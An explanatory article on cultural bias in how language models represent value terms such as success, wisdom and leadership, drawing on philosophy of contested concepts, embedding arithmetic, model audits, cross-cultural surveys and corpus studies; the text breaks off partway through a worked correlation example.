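# Cultural bias in what language models mean by wisdom, leadership, success and other value terms

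## What value terms mean and how models learn them

A language model is a program that produces text one small piece at a time, after training on a very large collection of existing writing. A model is culturally biased when its output tends to fit the outlook of some cultures better than others. Value terms, such as wisdom, leadership, success, freedom and justice, are especially prone to this bias. They both describe and praise, so calling a neighbour wise says something about how she thinks and also expresses approval of it. Communities attach different heroes, examples and stories to these words, and some communities have written far more of the text that models learn from than others have. One community's picture of success can therefore appear in a model's answers as if it were the meaning of the word.

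In *What Makes for a Good Life?*, Tafarodi, Bonn and colleagues (2011) asked 431 university students in Canada, China, India and Japan to imagine themselves at 85, near the end of their lives, and list six signs that would show them they had lived well. The instructions offered "worthy", "good", "successful" and "meaningful" as names for the same thing because the linguist Anna Wierzbicka, who holds that all languages share a small set of simple meanings, had pointed out that these English words translate badly. The lists had a lot in common across the four countries, and the remaining differences fitted what the researchers took to be each group's ethos.

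Two people who faced much the same question elsewhere answered it very differently. In *Overcoming existential loneliness*, a cross-cultural study, a Chinese participant called Kwan, who expects to end up in hospital, takes comfort in children and grandchildren who are doing well, and describes success as belonging "not only to my own but to my whole family". The psychologist Cynthia Levine quotes an American on what has made his life good. He cares somewhat what others think, but he relies more on his own sense of who he is and doesn't need anyone's approval for how he lives.

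Two quotations are too little evidence to compare two countries, but Levine and her co-authors also had survey data from 1,805 adults across the United States and 1,027 in the Tokyo area. Education level, which an outsider can check, predicted life satisfaction more strongly in Japan, while where people placed themselves on a ladder representing their community predicted it more strongly in the United States. These results show what is associated with well-being and are only indirect evidence of what people mean by success, but they suggest the same difference as the quotations.

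### Contested concepts and rival conceptions

Names of objects vary between cultures too. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2025), a survey of research on culture in language technology, gives the example of extra sweet, creamy coffee, which is called "Kopi Ga Dai" in Singaporean English and a "double-double" in Canada. The two drinks differ a good deal, and someone who has confused them can taste both to find that out, but there is no such test for what different cultures mean by "success".

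Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, began from a similar contrast. Two people can dispute whether a picture was painted in oils or tempera while agreeing on how to use those words, but if they dispute whether it is a work of art, they disagree about the proper use of the term. Gallie gave four conditions for a concept to be contested in this way. It must praise an achievement. The achievement must be internally complex, although the praise goes to the whole. People must be able to describe it in rival ways by ranking its parts differently in importance. The concept must also be open, meaning that new circumstances can change what counts as the achievement in ways nobody can specify in advance.

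Gallie's example is an imaginary sport, similar to skittles, in which supporters call whichever team they think plays best "the champions". There are no points or judges. Some supporters value speed most, while others value direction or spin. Nobody can bowl with speed alone, so every team has some of each quality, and supporters disagree about their order of importance. Success fits this example fairly well. It can include income, family standing, mastery of a craft and peace of mind, and people who agree on what it includes may still rank those things differently.

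Gallie's example of democracy is the most relevant to cultural bias. Democracy can mean primarily that a majority can choose and remove governments, that every citizen has an equal chance of political leadership, or that citizens continuously take part in running things. Gallie wrote that people in the West commonly treat the power to remove governments as an absolute requirement. He thought they had mistaken a truth about how democracy developed in the West for a truth about democracy anywhere. Researchers now make a very similar criticism of language models.

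Gallie's account is harder to apply to differences between cultures than it first appears, because he added three further conditions. Users of the concept must know that others contest their use, and must defend it against them. All sides must trace their use back to an original exemplar whose authority they accept. It must also be plausible that competition between the uses sustains or improves the exemplar's achievement. Gallie needed the last two conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a confusion in which people use one word for two things. For democracy, he loosened the exemplar condition and accepted historically independent traditions if they were similar enough. A student in Nagoya and a student in Toronto have probably never defended their uses of "success" against each other, and it is not obvious what common exemplar they would appeal to. So two cultures that differ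 over success may be contesting one concept, or they may have two similar concepts that dictionaries treat as translations of each other.

Rawls (1971), in *A Theory of Justice*, suggests what the parties might share by separating the concept of justice from the various conceptions of it. A conception is a worked-out set of principles for assigning rights and duties and dividing the benefits of cooperation, and the concept is the role that all such sets have in common. People with opposed conceptions can agree that institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims, because each can interpret "arbitrary" and "proper" according to their own conception. Rawls adds that the distinction "settles no important questions".

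Rawls was writing about justice in the basic institutions of a society, so applying his distinction between concept and conception to success or wisdom is an extension, though a useful one. A definition of success can be as thin as Rawls's concept, something like reaching what is worth reaching. But a story about a successful woman requires a conception of success, because she has to have done something in particular. Rawls could also write down a general description that everyone accepts, whereas Gallie denied that his contested terms had any one clearly definable general use that could serve as the standard. He held that the general use of "democracy" consists of the rival uses themselves.

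### Meaning, association, story and endorsement

When two groups seem to differ over a word such as "success", they may differ in any of four things: its conceptual content, its associations, the cultural narratives around it, or their endorsement of it. Conceptual content is whatever a use of the word must involve for speakers to be talking about the same thing. Associations are the words and ideas that it regularly brings to mind or appears beside in text, such as money, exams or grandchildren. A cultural narrative is the typical hero, metaphor or plot through which a community presents the word, such as the founder who left college and proved everyone wrong, or the eldest daughter whose exam result improves her whole household's prospects. Endorsement is how much someone wants success or thinks others should want it.

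Researchers can easily measure one of these and draw a conclusion about another. *The Structure of the Chinese Material Value Scale* reports that, on a questionnaire about material possessions, the items on success and happiness formed a single factor among Chinese respondents, which means roughly that people who agreed with statements of one kind also agreed with the other. American studies had found two separate factors. The finding concerns which statements people endorse together, so it doesn't show that success and happiness mean nearly the same thing in China. Because the scale behaves so differently in the two groups, it may also lack measurement invariance, meaning that it may not measure the same thing in both.

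A case from Ghana is harder to classify. In *Cultural Models of Well-Being Implicit in Four Ghanaian Languages*, participants offered local words whose English glosses include "success", "flourishing" and "fulfilled". In the interviews, these words referred to comfort and material security, whereas the English glosses suggest inner growth to an English-speaking psychologist. Speakers of three of the languages also used a phrase that translates as "life is well for someone", which is an onlooker's judgement. If material comfort is part of what the Akan word for success means, "success" is a loose translation. If comfort is only what comes to mind first, the Akan and English words may have the same meaning but different associations. It is hard to tell from interviews like these which is true.

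How highly people rank a value and what they mean by it can also vary separately. Tafarodi and colleagues had their students rate ten basic values, including security and power, on a scale from 0 (opposed to my principles) to 8 (of supreme importance). They argue that two people who both give security an 8 need not value it in the same way. One might seek it in savings and the other in a house full of relatives. Two people may also agree on what power is while only one of them wants it. A questionnaire that collects only the ratings will show the disagreement over power but not the one over security.

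### From contexts to numbers

A language model has no upbringing, so it learns what value terms mean from text. The idea that text might teach much of a word's meaning predates language models. In the 1950s, linguists including Zellig Harris and J. R. Firth observed that words with similar meanings tend to occur in similar surroundings. This is called the distributional hypothesis. A reader who has never met the word "tempera" can soon get a fair idea of what it is from reading about painters who mix it with egg yolk and complain that it dries faster than oil.

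An embedding turns the hypothesis into arithmetic. It is a list of numbers that represents a word or a text, and a program computes it from the contexts in which the word or text occurs. In the simplest version each number counts how often the word appears near some other word. Modern systems use hundreds or thousands of numbers, most of which have no readable label. Words that keep similar company get lists that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity:

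$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2+\dots+u_nv_n}{\sqrt{u_1^2+\dots+u_n^2}\;\sqrt{v_1^2+\dots+v_n^2}}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Some studies instead report cosine distance, which is one minus the similarity.

In an invented example, each word has two numbers in each of two collections of text, A and B. The first number reflects how often the word appears near talk of home and relatives, and the second reflects how often it appears near talk of money and work.

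| Word (all figures invented) | Corpus A | Corpus B |
|---|---|---|
| family | (4, 1) | (4, 1) |
| wealth | (1, 4) | (1, 4) |
| success | (2, 5) | (4, 2) |

In corpus A, the similarity of success to wealth is (2×1 + 5×4) / (√29 × √17), or 22/22.2, which is 0.99. Its similarity to family is 13/22.2, or 0.59. In corpus B, success is closer to family, at 18/18.4, or 0.98, than to wealth, at 12/18.4, or 0.65. If the two corpora are combined, with nine parts of A to one of B, success becomes (2.2, 4.7), with a similarity of 0.98 to wealth and 0.63 to family. These values are close to those from corpus A alone. The proportions of the mixture are enough to associate success with wealth, without anyone deciding that it should be.

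A similarity of 0.98 between success and family shows only that the two words appear in similar contexts. A corpus full of stories in which success wrecks families could produce that score, and so could one in which success means having a thriving family. Cosine similarity is good evidence of association, some evidence of narrative, and poor evidence of content or endorsement. Unlike those in the toy example, embeddings from separate corpora do not normally share axes, so researchers compare the pattern of similarities within each corpus rather than the raw coordinates. The semantic alignment of a word and its translation is the degree to which they have the same pattern of neighbours.

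Present-day language models learn their embeddings by predicting the next word. In pre-training, the model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (strictly, every next token, which may be a piece of a word). Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word that actually came next gets a higher probability, and repeats this across the whole corpus. After "Her parents knew she was a success when she", for example, the next word could be "graduated", "married" or "bought", and the model's error is lowest when its probabilities match how often writers in the corpus continue in each way. The model also computes a new embedding for each word in context, so "success" has a different embedding in a business column than in an obituary.

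A pre-trained model continues text in any of the voices its corpus contains. Developers then turn it into an assistant through post-training, using examples of good answers and ratings, by people or other models, of which of two answers is better. Whoever writes the examples and rating instructions has some view of what good marriage advice sounds like, so this stage can favour one of the many narratives the model learned in pre-training. In *WorldView-Bench*, Mushtaq, Taj and colleagues (2025) attribute cultural bias to both the pre-training data and later design choices, but they assert this in passing and do not test it.

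### Three things that studies call bias

"Bias" turns out to need as much care as "success", because researchers use it for three different measurements.

One measure of bias is the distance between a model's answers and those of a human reference group. The most direct way to measure it is to give the model a survey. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025), whose title refers to Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, uses prompts that ask how important chances for promotion would be in an ideal job and allow only a number from 1 to 5 as the answer. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) instead examines advice. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were given ten personal dilemmas, on subjects such as arranged marriage and contradicting a manager, for users from ten countries. Two other language models scored the 840 answers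 from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). Jeripity Venkata then subtracted from each score a national average from the World Values Survey, a large international poll, converted to the same scale. For example, if advice to an Indian user about a woman's career after marriage scores 3.9 and the Indian survey figure is 2.08, the gap is 1.82. Across all answers, the advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey figures. The gap reached 1.85 for Nigeria, while for Japan it was −0.43, meaning the advice was more collectivist than the survey average.

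That subtraction is less reliable than the decimals suggest. One number comes from a language model's rating of a piece of advice and the other from people's answers to a survey question on a related topic (attitudes to divorce stand in for arranged marriage), so a 3 on one scale may not mean the same as a 3 on the other. The survey figures also make Japan more individualist than the United States, 4.07 against 3.52, a result that depends heavily on the choice of questions. Comparisons between the three models are safer because all three are measured the same way.

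A model's default answer, the one it gives when the prompt names no culture, can be closer to its answers for one country than for another. Chang, Qu and Li (2026), in *Metaphors We Compute By*, had a Gemini model complete "Success is like ...", and the same for time, death, family and freedom, twenty times for each of five countries and twenty times with no country named. They converted each sentence into an embedding and measured the cosine distance from the centre of the no-country group to the centre of each country's group. In twenty comparisons of the United States with Japan, China, India or Brazil, the default was significantly nearer the United States in six and nearer the other country in two; twelve showed no significant difference. The lean towards the United States was strongest for death. Success showed no such lean. Its only significant result put the default nearer Japan,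 at the weakest significance level the researchers report, and one such result among twenty tests could easily be chance.

This comparison uses no human answers. The model produced the American metaphors for "United States", and Americans may not recognise them. A model's default metaphors could fall halfway between its American and Indian ones even if both sets were caricatures.

The last measurement is whether a model's answers change with the language of the prompt. Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), in *Cultural tendencies in generative AI*, gave OpenAI's GPT a large set of psychological measures in Chinese and in English. The Chinese answers were more interdependent, treating a person as part of a group, and more holistic, giving more weight to context. ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, showed the same pattern. Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*,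 tested eight models with 30 to 60 items per main experiment and found almost no overall effect of language, only scattered shifts by particular models on particular tasks. Sun and Wang wrote their own items because Lu and colleagues had not released theirs, and they also required the models to justify each answer. The disagreement could come from either of these differences or from the use of newer models. At the least, the effect does not appear under every reasonable wording. Both studies also tested general orientations, and a shift in orientation is only indirect evidence that a word like "success" changes its meaning between languages.

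A model can do badly on one of these measurements and well on another. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, GPT-5.4's scores were furthest from the survey figures, with a mean gap of 0.92, compared with 0.46 for Gemini. But when the user's stated country stayed the same and only the language changed, GPT-5.4 was the only one of the three models whose scores did not move significantly. Claude's became slightly more collectivist in the local language, and Gemini's slightly more individualist. GPT-5.4's shift of 0.09 points was not much smaller than Gemini's significant shift of 0.14, however.

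Conversely, a model's advice could match Indian survey answers in Hindi and American ones in English. It would then show no gap from either group but a large effect of language. Whether that is bias or appropriate adaptation depends on what one thinks a person who writes in Hindi is asking for.

### Language, country and culture

All of these measurements require deciding which people or texts belong to which culture, and in practice researchers decide by country or language. Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs*, reviewed 90 papers on the subject and found none that explicitly defined culture. Of these papers, 37 used region as a proxy for culture, 35 used language, and 17 used both together.

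Neither language nor country is a very good stand-in for culture. The students in Toronto and Mumbai all answered Tafarodi and colleagues in English, and the researchers concede that the Mumbai students might have answered differently in Marathi. Jeripity Venkata's audit also used English prompts for Nigeria, the country with the largest gap, so its design cannot separate the effect of language from that of nationality there. Countries are not culturally uniform either. Liu and colleagues mention that tofu pudding is typically sweet in the south of China and salty in the north, and ideas of leadership probably vary within a country at least as much.

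A sample can also be narrower than the country it represents. The Canadians in the good-life study were students of Western European ethnicity at a single university. Tafarodi and colleagues compare studying culture through such students to exploring the world's cuisines at branches of McDonald's, where the menus are more alike than different, so their results probably understate how much people in the four countries differ. Similarly, a finding about prompts in Chinese concerns a language that people write in Beijing, Taipei and Singapore, and a model's distance from "India" is its distance from a national average that individual Indians may not share.

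## What surveys of people find in wisdom, leadership and success

We need to know what people in the West and elsewhere think wisdom is before we can say that a language model has a Western idea of it. There is a fair amount of evidence on wisdom and leadership. Psychologists have asked people on five continents to judge who is wise, and management researchers have asked managers in most of the world's countries what makes an outstanding leader. Far fewer researchers have asked people in several countries what success is, and they have mostly asked about careers.

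### Wisdom

Some philosophical traditions connect wisdom mainly with reasoning, and others with sensitivity to the people and circumstances involved. Older research left open whether ordinary people's ideas of wisdom differ in the same way. Takahashi and Overton suggested in 2002 that Western cultures stress cognitive characteristics more than other cultures do, but other researchers found that Westerners stress social and emotional characteristics too. Psychologists had also done little research outside rich Western countries. One study of how people judge each other included three East Asian samples, but with only 60 to 91 participants at each site.

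*Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues, 2024) reports a much larger test, with about 2,700 people in 16 samples. The samples included North American students, Meitei people in India, and speakers of Sepedi and Zulu in South Africa. The researchers grouped the samples into eight regions.

Participants read short descriptions of people, such as a scientist who gathers information about plants and animals, or a teacher who educates 12-year-olds about local history. The ten people in the study were a scientist, a teacher, a doctor, a politician, a religious person, a fair person, a 75-year-old, a 45-year-old, a 12-year-old and the participant. Each participant imagined them all facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer, and compared one of the ten with the others. For example, a participant might judge whether the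 teacher was more or less likely than the scientist to think logically, or to care for others' feelings. With 19 characteristics and nine comparisons, a participant could make up to 171 judgements. Participants also rated how wise, knowledgeable and understanding each person was, but were not asked to define wisdom.

Rudnev and colleagues found that the characteristics formed two groups, with ratings in each group tending to rise and fall together. They called the first reflective orientation, which includes thinking before acting, thinking logically, controlling emotions and applying past experience. The second, socio-emotional awareness, includes caring for others' feelings, attending to one's own emotions and recognising that one might be wrong. Both groups appeared in all eight regions. The people whom participants rated wisest scored high on both, but reflective orientation correlated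 more strongly with wisdom (0.47) than socio-emotional awareness did (0.23). Participants rated the scientist wiser than the teacher, although they saw the two as about equally reflective and the teacher as more caring.

The regions agreed almost perfectly on which of the ten people are reflective (an average correlation of 0.97 between regions), but less on who is socially and emotionally aware (0.81). Rudnev and colleagues suggest that local norms govern acts of care more than they govern logic or self-control, so whether people expect a doctor to attend to feelings may vary by country.

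Another regional difference is harder to interpret. In India, China, South Africa, Slovakia, and Japan and South Korea (which the researchers combined), participants rated a person who seemed more caring as less wise than an equally reflective person who seemed less caring. Seeming more caring did not significantly lower wisdom ratings in North America, South America or Morocco. Older research would have suggested the opposite pattern, at least for Asia.

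Part of this may be arithmetic. The five regions with the penalty are exactly the five where judgements of reflection and care were most closely correlated, at 0.75 to 0.88. In the other three the correlation was between 0.33 and 0.58. In a simple regression on standardised scores, the weight of care (C) in predicting wisdom (W), with reflection (R) held constant, is

$$\beta_C=\frac{r_{WC}-r_{WR}\,r_{RC}}{1-r_{RC}^2}$$

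The correlations for all regions together (0.23, 0.47 and 0.69) give a weight of −0.18, close to the −0.15 that Rudnev and colleagues estimated with a more elaborate model. If only the last correlation changes, to South America's 0.41, the weight becomes +0.04. The negative weight can therefore appear or vanish even if people connect care with wisdom just as closely, so its presence in one group and not another is weak evidence that Chinese and Peruvian participants have different ideas of wisdom.

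The shared structure may reflect how people judge each other in general more than how they judge wisdom in particular. Reflection and socio-emotional awareness resemble two dimensions, roughly competence and warmth, that psychologists repeatedly find in people's judgments of others. The correlations for "knowledgeable" were 0.50 and 0.21, almost the same as for "wise". The researchers also took the 19 characteristics from existing scholarship on wisdom. They acknowledge that more specific behaviours, such as praying, might have produced further dimensions, and they conclude only that there are at least two.

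### When equal scores mean different things

Answers from two countries can be compared only if the questionnaire measures the same thing in both, a condition called measurement invariance. Suppose that people in two countries rate the statement "A good leader is decisive" on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average in both is 5.5. If people in country A take "decisive" to mean acting quickly and alone, while people in country B take it to mean holding firm to what the group has settled after long discussion, the equal averages don't show that the two countries value the same quality in a leader.

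Psychologists represent this with a simple equation, in which an answer *x* depends on an underlying attitude *η* that nobody can observe directly:

$$x=\tau+\lambda\eta$$

The loading *λ* is how much the answer changes when the attitude changes by one point, and the intercept *τ* is the answer that someone with an attitude of zero would give. Suppose the attitude is how much a person admires leaders who decide alone. In country A the average attitude is 4, the loading is 1 and the intercept is 1.5, so the average answer is 1.5 + 1 × 4 = 5.5. In country B the average attitude is 2, the loading is 0.5 and the intercept is 4.5, so the average answer is also 5.5.

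Researchers can detect the difference only by looking at several items together. In country A, people who want a decisive leader will also tend to want one who acts without waiting for agreement. This connection will be weaker in country B. Researchers test for such differences in steps. The first is configural invariance, which means that the same items group together in each country. The Chinese questionnaire on material values failed this test because its success and happiness items formed one group, where American researchers had found two. Metric invariance also requires equal loadings, and scalar invariance requires equal intercepts as well. Strictly speaking, comparing national averages requires scalar invariance.

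Rudnev and colleagues found partial metric invariance. On a fit index where values above 0.9 are acceptable, their model scored 0.922 when each region had its own loadings and 0.901 when all regions shared them. When the researchers let the loadings of three items vary by region, it scored 0.912, a small enough drop from 0.922 to accept. They could not test intercepts, which are zero by design when every answer is a comparison between two people. In their discussion, they describe the two dimensions as invariant across regions, a somewhat stronger claim than this result supports.

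One of the three items was "consider someone else's perspective". It was associated with caring and slightly negatively with reflection in the Chinese data, but with reflection and hardly at all with caring in the Indian data. Perhaps Chinese participants took it to mean consideration for others and Indian participants took it to mean a way to reach a better judgement, although the researchers saw no meaningful pattern across the regions.

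Passing such a test does not prove that people share a meaning. The test detects items that behave differently from the others in the same questionnaire. If people in one country understood every item differently, and the differences were parallel, the items could still group together as they do elsewhere.

### Leadership

According to implicit leadership theory, people compare a new manager with the idea they already have of a leader, and accept the manager as a leader to the extent that the two match. Researchers in the GLOBE (Global Leadership and Organizational Behavior Effectiveness) Project took this theory from Lord and Maher's 1991 work and extended it from individuals to nations. They hypothesized that members of a society share expectations of leaders and that their cultural values influence those expectations.

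According to *Literature Review of GLOBE's CLT*, the management scholar Robert House had the idea for GLOBE in 1991 because he thought charismatic leadership might apply everywhere and could find few studies of the question. A charismatic leader, in this sense, inspires people with a vision and with confidence that they can achieve it. In the project's first large test, more than 15,000 middle managers at about 800 companies in food, finance and telecommunications rated how much each attribute on a long list helps or hinders a person in being an outstanding leader.

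Den Hartog, House and colleagues (1999), in *Culture specific and cross culturally generalizable implicit leadership theories*, reported on managers' views of leadership in 62 cultures. Managers everywhere thought it helps a leader to be trustworthy, just and honest, to plan ahead, to encourage people and build their confidence, and to communicate well, and that being ruthless, irritable, egocentric or a loner is a hindrance. Other attributes, such as being ambitious, cautious, sensitive, individualistic, status-conscious or willing to take risks, counted as strengths in some countries and as weaknesses, or as not very important, in others. Den Hartog and colleagues concluded that specific aspects of charismatic leadership have strong support across cultures, as they had predicted. These findings are based on country averages, so plenty of individual managers may disagree.

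The agreement is less informative than the length of the list suggests. Several of the universal attributes are close to being praise already, and hardly anyone would say that an outstanding leader is untrustworthy. "Just" is itself a value term. If managers in Lagos and Vienna agree that a leader should be just, one still has to ask what each of them thinks a just leader does about a promotion for which her nephew is a candidate. Rawls's remark that people can share the concept of justice and oppose each other's conceptions of it applies here too. The disputed attributes tend to describe more and praise less, and it is there that managers part ways. ("Enthusiastic", which also divided countries, is an exception, at least to an English-speaking ear.)

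GLOBE's researchers also defined leadership themselves, as the ability to influence, motivate and enable others to contribute to the effectiveness and success of their organisations. A village elder or the head of a large family fits that definition awkwardly. The researchers had therefore partly set the concept before any manager answered, and the ratings are best read as evidence of what managers want from someone in the role.

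GLOBE's 2004 book, *Culture, Leadership, and Organizations*, grouped the attributes into six broad kinds of leadership and scored 62 societies on these and on nine dimensions of culture. Researchers could then test whether a society that tries hard to avoid uncertainty, for example, also wants a particular kind of leader. Researchers have since given GLOBE's items to language models.

*The New GLOBE Project Integrative Model of Outstanding Leadership* (Cotton, Javidan and colleagues, 2026) presents the newest version. It draws on answers in 60 languages from 44,971 managers and professionals in 134 societies, which together hold over 95% of the world's population. The researchers tried to replicate the earlier model and then built a reconfigured one with eight dimensions. Six are "light side" behaviours for leaders to aspire to, and two are "dark side" behaviours to avoid. Cotton and colleagues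 report that the new model is valid and reliable for individuals and for societies. But the number of dimensions has changed with the societies and methods analysed, so it would be a mistake to treat either set as the natural parts of leadership.

The main result is close to the one from 1999. According to the University of Bamberg's *What makes an outstanding leader?* (2026), strategic visionary leadership and team-oriented leadership contribute most to outstanding leadership across the 134 societies, and self-serving leadership hinders it most. Societies differ in how strongly they value particular behaviours. People judging a model probably gain most from the wider coverage, because more than twice as many societies now have human scores.

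### Success

There is less evidence on success. The lists of signs of a good life that Tafarodi and colleagues collected from students come closest to showing what people think success in life is, but they cover only four countries. Polls more often measure how much people want success. According to Telugu Times' *Statista survey*, 59% of South Africans and 53% of Indians put "being successful" among the three most important things in their lives in 2025, but these figures don't show what they hope to succeed at.

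Most of the research on what people mean by these terms is about careers, and much of it comes from one international group, the Cross-Cultural Collaboration on Contemporary Careers. *Career success across 11 countries* (Shen, Demel and colleagues, 2015) is based on interviews that members of the group held in 2005 and 2006 with 226 people, in the interviewees' own languages. The interviewees were business people, nurses and manual workers, some aged 30 or under and some 50 or over. They talked through their working lives and then said what they would describe as success. Each national team sorted the answers into categories in its own language, and the teams then agreed on a common set of categories and sorted all the answers again.

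The table gives the most frequent meanings in five of the countries. Equal numbers are ties, and a dash means the category was outside the country's top four ranks.

| Meaning of career success | United States | Serbia | China | Japan | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Achievement, such as pay and promotion | 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Features of the work, such as challenge | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |
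| Satisfaction | – | 1 | – | – | 4 |
| Learning and development | – | – | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Making a difference | 2 | – | – | – | 2 |
| Balance between work and the rest of life | – | 1 | – | – | – |
| Survival and security | – | – | 2 | – | – |
| Good relations at work | – | 2 | – | – | – |
| Recognition | 2 | – | – | 2 | – |
| Job performance | 2 | – | – | – | – |

Achievement, including financial achievement, was among the top meanings in all eleven countries. The differences between countries do not follow an East-West divide. Americans and Malaysians both put making a difference second, and Americans and Japanese both put recognition second. China and Japan, which researchers often treat as one cultural region, differ on security. Shen and colleagues think the two countries' economies may explain this difference better than their values do.

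A meaning is more likely to be found everywhere when the categories are broad. *Career Success Across The Globe* (Mayrhofer, Briscoe and colleagues, 2016) quotes people from the same interview project whose answers all count as financial achievement. A Chinese man in his fifties says career success should include "a relatively high income, a car and a house". A white South African man of 35 wants to be financially independent by 40 or 45 and has no interest in millions. Their answers suggest quite different stories about how a life goes well. The interviews are good evidence of cultural narrative at this level of detail, but counting answers by category loses most of that evidence.

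The counts are also somewhat unstable. Shen and colleagues list learning among the top meanings in Austria, Spain, China, Japan, Malaysia, South Africa and Costa Rica. Mayrhofer and colleagues, describing the interview stage of the same project, say it was important in Austria, China, Costa Rica, Malaysia, Serbia and the United States. The two articles may use different cut-offs, but with about twenty interviews per country, a few answers can decide whether a country appears to care about learning.

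The group later turned the interviews into a questionnaire, described in *Here, There, & Everywhere* (Briscoe, Kaše and colleagues, 2021). They cut 76 meanings that interviewees had mentioned to 63, then had 364 people in 13 countries sort these into groups. They tested a questionnaire on 4,438 people in 16 countries, dropped items and merged groups that performed poorly, and gave the final version to 13,859 people in 20 countries. Seven dimensions remained: financial security, financial success, learning and development, work-life balance, positive work relationships, positive impact and entrepreneurship. Starting from interviews is much better than translating an American scale, but this process favours meanings shared across many countries, because one that matters in only two or three is likely to be dropped. Promotion has no dimension of its own, although interviewees in most of the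 eleven countries had mentioned it.

Briscoe and colleagues tested for measurement invariance with a method that tolerates small differences and counts how many loadings and intercepts deviate in some country. Between 4% and 18% deviated for each dimension, below the usual limit of 25%. But those figures average loadings and intercepts. For financial success, almost all the loadings matched but about a third of the intercepts did not, and intercepts matter most when comparing national averages. For financial security, at least in ratings of importance, no loadings and only 8% of intercepts deviated.

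The survey and the interviews differ on that dimension. In the interviews, survival and security was among the top meanings only in China, Costa Rica and Mexico. In the survey, Slovenia and the United States attached the most importance to financial security, and Mexico came sixteenth of twenty. The samples differ, and Mayrhofer and colleagues report that the global financial crisis made security more prominent in people's minds. The questions also differ, because interviewees bring up their own ideas about success, somewhat as in a word-association test, while survey respondents rate ideas they are given. An American may not think to mention being able to pay for food and rent but still rate it very important. A model's free answer to "What is success?" is therefore better compared with interviews, and its rating of an item from 1 to 5 with a survey.

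The same term can mean different things in different cultures. Briscoe and colleagues give the example of a career as a "calling". In the American research that introduced the idea, it refers to religion or a deity. Other researchers who studied calling among Chinese college students found duty, meaning and purpose, altruism and active behaviour. People interviewed for a Chinese career-success scale also named taking care of one's family as a meaning of success, while those interviewed for an American scale did not.

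Americans also distinguish their own idea of success from the one they attribute to their society. In the *Success Index*, a US survey, 97% said that pursuing one's interests and talents was closer to their personal definition, and 92% said that fame and fortune was closer to society's. People may give the more respectable answer when asked about themselves. Gallup describes a part of the survey that makes this harder, in which respondents saw profiles of two people, each with six characteristics drawn at random from 76, and said which person was more successful. Still, the gap is so wide that "the American idea of success" could mean either definition. A model that equates success with fame and fortune would match the definition most Americans attribute to their society but contradict the one nearly all of them give as their own.

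Outside careers, the largest related literature is on successful ageing. *Successful ageing criticisms and lay perspectives*, a review of work from 2012 to 2023, reports that studies in non-Western countries found elements that earlier accounts had overlooked, including spirituality, relationships between generations and passing on knowledge. These are plausible parts of success in life that a questionnaire about careers would probably miss.

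### Who answered, and for whom

The usefulness of a reference group depends on who was sampled. In Rudnev and colleagues' study, the participants in Canada, the United States, Ecuador and Peru were university students, while the Japanese and South Korean participants were 42 years old on average. Women made up 71% of the Chinese sample and 24% of the Slovak one. Differences between these groups may therefore be due to age, education or sex. The general agreement between them is more convincing because it held among people who differed in many ways besides nationality.

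GLOBE surveyed managers and, more recently, professionals. They know what organisations reward, but many of them hold or hope to hold the job they are describing. Cleaners and call-centre workers might rank fair allocation of shifts well above strategic vision in a leader. A model whose answers match the score for Nigeria therefore matches the views of Nigerian managers and professionals, who may have more in common with managers in Chicago than most Nigerians do.

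Views of success also vary with class. *Gender expectations, socioeconomic inequalities and definitions of career success* cites research from the 1960s in which middle- and upper-class students defined success as status, prestige and personal worthiness, while students whose fathers did unskilled manual work defined it as being wealthy. The career interviews contain a similar contrast between the South African who wants financial independence by 45 and Michael, a 55-year-old labourer from the same country, who would happily sweep floors all day so long as he has a job. "It's not about money, it's just about survival," he told the interviewer. An average of their answers would not represent either person's view of success.

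A national average represents some countries better than others. *Career Success Schemas and Their Contextual Embeddedness* compared how people in thirteen countries organise their ideas of career success, and found that the degree of agreement among compatriots varied. A model that is far from the national average is also far from most people where agreement is high, but it could still be close to a large group of citizens where agreement is low. Shen and colleagues add that the nation may be the wrong unit of analysis in Belgium and Canada, where language and culture divide the population.

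## What corpus studies find about abstract words in different languages

Researchers have compared large collections of text, called corpora, in dozens of languages to see whether a word and its translation appear alongside equivalent words. They use corpora because people who write encyclopaedia articles and news reports aren't choosing words such as "leader" and "success" for a researcher to read, as people filling in a leadership questionnaire are. Language models learn from much the same kind of text. Most of this research covers everyday vocabulary, of which value terms are a small part, and two of the main studies differ on whether abstract words vary more between languages than concrete ones do.

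### Comparing a word with its translation

Thompson, Roberts and Lupyan (2020), in *Cultural influences on word meanings revealed through large-scale semantic alignment*, compared 1,010 meanings in 41 languages. The words came from NorthEuraLex, a database that lists words for the same concepts in many languages of northern Eurasia, and the embeddings came from each language's Wikipedia. To compare "beautiful" with the French "beau", for example, the researchers used the two words' neighbours:

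1. Find the 100 words on the list that are closest to the English word, and record the cosine similarity of each.
2. Translate those neighbours into French, and record how similar each translation is to the French word.
3. Correlate the two sets of similarities.
4. Start again from the French word and its own 100 nearest neighbours, and average the two correlations.

The average is the pair's semantic alignment. Thompson and colleagues give "beautiful" and "beau" as an example of low alignment, with figures for the three nearest English neighbours.

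| Neighbour of "beautiful" | Similarity to "beautiful" | French translation | Similarity to "beau" |
|---|---|---|---|
| colourful | 0.55 | multicolore | 0.22 |
| love | 0.53 | aimer | 0.32 |
| delicate | 0.51 | fin | 0.20 |

A correlation depends on how far each number lies from the average of its own column. In English the differences are 0.02, 0 and −0.02, and in French they are −0.027, 0.073 and −0.047. Multiplying them in pairs, adding the products and dividing by the spread of the two columns gives

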